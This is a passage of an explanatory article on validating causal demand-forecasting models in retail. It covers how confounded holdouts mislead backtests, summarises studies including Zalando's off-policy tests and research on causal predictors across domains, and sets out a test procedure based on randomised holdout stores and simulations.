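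where C_h is the covariance of d and u in the holdout. If the chain keeps its policy, C_h equals C and the regression's mean squared error is s² − C²/Q = 2,500 − 900 = 1,600, the square of 40. If the chain promotes at random, C_h is zero and the error is s² + C²/Q = 3,400, the square of 58. The causal model's error is s² under any policy.

The regression has the smaller error whenever C_h is more than half of C. The correct uplift therefore has the smaller error in a backtest on a new policy only if that policy removes more than half of the confounding. This assumes that Q is the same in both periods. Random variation in sales adds equally to both models' errors, so it does not change the ranking.

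The conflict arises only when confounders are missing from the data. If the chain had recorded the season, the forecaster could add it to the regression and would not have to choose.

Marketing researchers often overlooked this. The web appendix to *The Sense and Non-sense of Holdout Sample Validation* lists 26 studies that corrected for confounding and judged their models on a holdout sample. Several cite better predictions as support for the corrected model. In a holdout with the same confounding, however, the correction alone raises the error, so the improvement must have come from something else, such as extra inputs. The appendix also reports simulations with yes-or-no purchases and with customers who respond differently from one another. The uncorrected model predicted better when the holdout was confounded, and the corrected model predicted better when the holdout was not.

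### When two models forecast equally well

A holdout can also fail to distinguish a model with the correct price effect from one with a wrong effect. Suppose the forecaster has an instrument, such as supplier funding, that changes the price but not demand. They can predict the price from the instrument and add the residual, the part of the price this prediction misses, to the sales model as an extra input. Hidden demand influences the price only through the residual, so with the residual held fixed, the remaining price changes come from the instrument and the model can learn their true effect. Alternatively, they can add the instrument itself as an input instead of the residual. Ebbes and colleagues prove that in a linear regression both versions have the same error on a confounded holdout, although only the version with the residual has the correct price effect.

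Hong and colleagues ran this comparison in their simulated market for facial tissues, where the true effect of every price is known. They raised or lowered prices by 10% in 32 ways and compared each model's predicted ratio of new to old sales with the true ratio. Scoring the ratio keeps errors in the level of sales from affecting the score for price response. The table gives the results for LightGBM when prices reacted to hidden demand.

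| Extra input | Forecast error | Error in the predicted price response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 9.2% |
| Leftover price | 30.1% | 6.4% |
| Instruments themselves | 30.6% | 15.3% |

Adding the instruments as inputs improved the forecast but pushed the price-response error above the 14.4% that would result from assuming price has no effect. A forecaster risks the same bias amplification by adjusting for supplier funding. The instruments raised the price-response error for all six models that used them as inputs, in one case to 19.3%.

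Iyer measured how often accuracy is misleading in a larger set of simulated stores, using plans that no merchant in the training data had tried. The plans included 50% and 60% price cuts, lasting changes in the regular price, promotions moved to quiet weeks and no promotions at all. Each simulated world had 25 fitted models: 12 versions of a neural network, 12 of LightGBM and one log-linear regression. Among all 25, those that forecast ordinary weeks better also tended to predict the new plans better, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.66 (1 would mean identical rankings).

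In most worlds where merchants promoted in strong weeks, the relation reversed among versions of the neural network, with correlations as low as −0.69. The versions that forecast best had learned the most from the merchants' habits, including the misleading part. For LightGBM, the correlation stayed positive in every world. A backtest is therefore reasonable for discarding a poor type of model, but risky for tuning a neural network that will evaluate new promotions.

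Some confounded holdouts are easy to correct. Suppose the chain promotes more often in stores on good sites, but nobody recorded site quality. The forecaster can subtract each store's average sales and promotions in the holdout from its values there, as with fixed effects, then test how well each model predicts the differences. Ebbes and colleagues show that the model with the correct effect then has the smaller error. Confounders that change over time, such as a local festival, would still distort the comparison.

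### Zalando's off-policy tests

A test is on-policy if its promotions follow the same policy as those in the training data, and off-policy if they follow a different one. Schultz and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Zalando's DML Forecaster, which combines forecasts of demand and discount with an estimated elasticity. They compared it with a plain transformer that takes the planned discount as an input.

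The experiment began with simulated sales of about 4,500 articles over 100 weeks. Each week, a pricing rule used the last four weeks' sales to estimate when an article would sell out. It tended to deepen the discount by ten percentage points if stock was expected to last beyond the end of the season, and to reduce the discount if stock was expected to run out early. Discounts were therefore deepest when demand was weak, the opposite of the ice-cream chain's practice. For the on-policy test, the models forecast the next five weeks under this rule. For the off-policy test, they forecast the same weeks at fixed discounts between 0% and 50%.

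| Average absolute error | On-policy | Off-policy | Price effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 11.5 | 16.3 | 45.8 |
| DML Forecaster | 10.0 | 12.4 | 25.0 |

The simulation was easier to model than a real market in two ways. The pricing rule used only stock and recent sales, which were available to both models, so there was no hidden confounder like the festival. Simulated demand also fell linearly as the price rose, and Schultz and colleagues built that linear form into both models, whereas a forecaster does not know the shape of the real demand curve.

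They tested the models on real sales from Cyber Week, when Zalando discounts many articles far more deeply than usual. In the off-policy version, they removed past Cyber Weeks and the weeks on either side from the training data and filled each gap with three consecutive weeks from elsewhere in the same article's history. In the on-policy version, they left the training data unchanged. The models forecast sales for Cyber Week and the week after it, for 410,500 articles in 2022, 208,212 in 2020 and 144,980 in 2019.

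The table gives the demand error, which counts expensive articles more heavily. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of zero sales scores 100. Schultz and colleagues fitted a separate SARIMAX model (ARIMA with seasonality and outside variables) to each article.

| Test | Year | DML Forecaster | Plain transformer | SARIMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | 2022 | 61.48 | 80.03 | 81.33 |
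| Off-policy | 2020 | 65.94 | 88.05 | 78.98 |
| Off-policy | 2019 | 63.61 | 63.18 | 73.03 |
| On-policy | 2022 | 60.00 | 54.73 | 81.08 |
| On-policy | 2020 | 62.50 | 57.37 | 78.75 |
| On-policy | 2019 | 61.85 | 57.29 | 69.59 |

With Cyber Week in the training data, the plain transformer had the lowest error every year, by about five points, so a retailer that keeps its discounts within the range it has used before would do better with that model. When Cyber Week was left out of training, the transformer's error rose by 25 to 31 points in both 2020 and 2022, while the DML Forecaster's rose by only one to three. In 2019 the two models had about the same error without Cyber Week, and the paper does not explain why.

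In Schultz and colleagues' results, SARIMAX sometimes had a lower off-policy error than the transformer-based methods, which contradicts their statement that both methods consistently outperformed it. In 2020, SARIMAX had a lower off-policy demand error than the plain transformer. On mean squared error, which large misses dominate, SARIMAX had the lowest off-policy error of the three methods in both 2019 and 2020. The on-policy ranking also depends on the measure, because the DML Forecaster had a slightly lower mean squared error than the plain transformer in 2022.

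Part of the DML Forecaster's advantage may not come from deep discounts. When Schultz and colleagues repeated the tests for three ordinary weeks in 2022, its off-policy demand error was still 4 to 7 points lower than the plain transformer's. The gap was larger in Cyber Week, at 19 points in 2022 and 22 in 2020, but the ordinary-week results suggest that replacing recent weeks of training data also hurts the plain transformer more.

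Cyber Week is also a weak test of the elasticity. Zalando still chose which articles to discount most, and people shop more that week at any price. Suppose the true elasticity is −2 and an article's discount rises from 10% to 30%, which multiplies its sales by 1.65. If the event adds another 20%, sales are 1.98 times their usual level. A model that has never seen a Cyber Week cannot forecast the extra 20%, so its forecast would have the smallest error with an elasticity of about −2.7, which also multiplies sales by about 1.98. A planner who then used −2.7 for a 30% discount in March would order too much.

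### Do causal models work better in new places?

Machine learning researchers have examined a related idea, that a model restricted to the causes of an outcome should stay accurate in a new setting because causes work the same way everywhere, while other associations may change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had several domains, meaning different groups or places, so they could fit a model in some and test it in another.

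They sorted each task's variables by what researchers know about their causes. For predicting diabetes, for example, past smoking counts as a cause, obesity as a possible cause and high blood pressure as a result of the disease. They then trained about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable were at least as accurate as models restricted to causes, in both familiar and new domains, and their accuracy fell no more between the two. In seven tasks, the models restricted to the most certain causes did little better than always predicting the most common outcome. In the five tasks that had variables caused by the outcome, adding them to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. Special methods for learning stable causal relationships did no better.

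Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the tasks hardly tested the theory. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, many variables labelled as causes, such as place of birth for predicting income, were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most between domains, while many of the other variables had a stable relationship with it. Either the labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders. In a small simulation, a model with all the variables predicted better than one restricted to causes, but the restricted model predicted better when they reversed the relationship between the non-causal variables and the outcome.

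Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the result to hidden confounders that differ between domains. Extra variables help because they partly stand in for these confounders. In a 2026 conference presentation of the work, *When Shifts Happen — Confounding is to Blame*, XGBoost was 70% accurate in new domains with Nastl and Hardt's causal variables and 77% accurate with all the variables.

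*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression when a few observations from the new domain are available. Causal knowledge supplies a shortlist of candidate models, and the new observations help to choose among them. The choice is reliable only if the candidates' errors in the new domain differ enough. If the gap halves, the forecaster needs about twice as many observations. Large shifts produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the new domain is very different from the old one.

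None of this contradicts the holdout result, because the planner asks a different question. In the 16 tasks, the model predicts from each person's characteristics as they are. High blood pressure helps to predict diabetes in a new group of people, but lowering a patient's blood pressure doesn't cure diabetes. Similarly, a chain that forecasts sales in a new region can use any variable that predicts well there. But when the planner decides to run a promotion, that decision breaks the old association between promotions and sales, because the promotion is no longer a sign of high demand. Machlanski and colleagues' simulation includes a break of this kind, but most of the 16 tasks probably do not.

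A model that forecasts a promotion's effect need not be restricted to direct causes of sales. For example, the planner's written forecast can belong in the adjustment set even though it affects sales only through the choice of promotion.

The results on the 16 tasks do give evidence against assuming that a causal effect is the same everywhere. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved children's results in Tennessee but much less in California. Similarly, an uplift measured in suburban stores may differ in city-centre ones.

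### A test procedure

Three tests can replace or supplement the ordinary backtest. Their results should be reported separately, because an average would hide the difference between a model that forecasts well under the current policy and one that estimates the causal effect correctly.

**Randomised holdout stores.** The chain sets aside a random group of stores before anyone fits a model. In each test week, it randomly picks half of them to run the promotion, so the season affects both halves equally. The forecaster does not use these weeks to fit any model. In the ice-cream example, if the test weeks include both seasons equally, comparing the two models' squared errors on these stores amounts to checking whether the measured uplift is closer to 30 or to 90. The forecaster can therefore report the measured uplift, with its margin of error, beside each model's prediction.

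If weekly sales vary by 20 tubs for reasons other than the season and the promotion, a test with 14 store-weeks has a 95% margin of error of about 21 tubs either way. That is narrow enough to reject an uplift of 90, but too wide to show that a promotion with a break-even point of 20 tubs is profitable. With 100 store-weeks, the margin is about 8 tubs, so a measured uplift of 30 would put the whole interval above the break-even point. Permanent differences between stores would widen these margins.

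The report should also give each model's error separately for promoted and unpromoted weeks, because stores still have to order the right total. If the plan includes several discount depths, the chain should randomise the depth too and report the uplift at each one.

After the test, the forecaster can add the randomised weeks to the training data. In Iyer's simulated stores, random promotions in 5% of the training weeks slightly reduced almost every model's errors on new plans. The random promotions could not show the effect of a price cut deeper than any the chain had tried.

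**Weeks with an unusual policy.** Some past weeks already contain promotions that broke the chain's habits. Examples are a big sales event, a supplier that suddenly withdrew its funding, or a wrong price in the system. The forecaster removes that event and similar ones from the training data, forecasts it, and then does the same for a few ordinary weeks. The report should include:

- the error with and without the event in the training data, for the unusual and the ordinary weeks
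- the average error with its sign at each discount depth, since forecasts that are increasingly too high at deeper discounts suggest that the model overstates the uplift
- anything besides the discount that changed in those weeks, such as advertising
- the results for price cuts alone, separately from cuts with a flyer or display

The choice of which price cuts to include in a test can change its conclusion. In Iyer's test on breakfast products, the price rules reduced the neural network's error on price cuts alone. When the test included deep cuts with a flyer or display, the same rules raised the error from 39% to 43% of sales.

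**Simulated data with known effects.** The forecaster generates sales from the chain's causal graph, hides the festival, and checks whether the method finds the uplift built into the simulation. Hong and colleagues generate each dataset twice from the same random draws, once with discounts that follow hidden demand and once with discounts that don't. Any difference in a model's score between the two versions is then due to the confounding. The forecaster can vary the strength of the hidden demand in the same way and report the ratio of predicted to true uplift at each level.

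It also helps to run the test on a model that should fail. Iyer's audit of models that split a forecast into baseline and uplift included some trained on prices shuffled across weeks, so they could not have learned the effect of price. A check that deeper price cuts never lower the forecast caught all of these models, but a comparison with actual sales did not. The price check also rejected two LightGBM models with roughly correct uplifts, because a tree model's forecast moves in steps and can dip slightly as the price falls.

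The report should show how forecast errors affect decisions. In Iyer's tests on new plans, models that could not distinguish a lasting price change from a temporary cut lost up to 9.6% of revenue when choosing among five regular prices. When choosing which weeks to promote, every model lost 2% or less, because that choice only requires ranking the uplifts correctly. A model with a poor uplift estimate may therefore be good enough for scheduling promotions but not for setting prices or ordering stock.

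The person who writes a simulation also sets the true effects that a method is tested against. *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* therefore validates its results on a second generator with more varied elasticities and, for one test, on a third that is independent of the other two. A forecaster with only one simulator can at least run it with several price curves, including one that the model cannot reproduce. A method that fails in a simulation built on the forecaster's own assumptions is unlikely to work in real stores, but passing does not show that the chain's uplift is 30 tubs.
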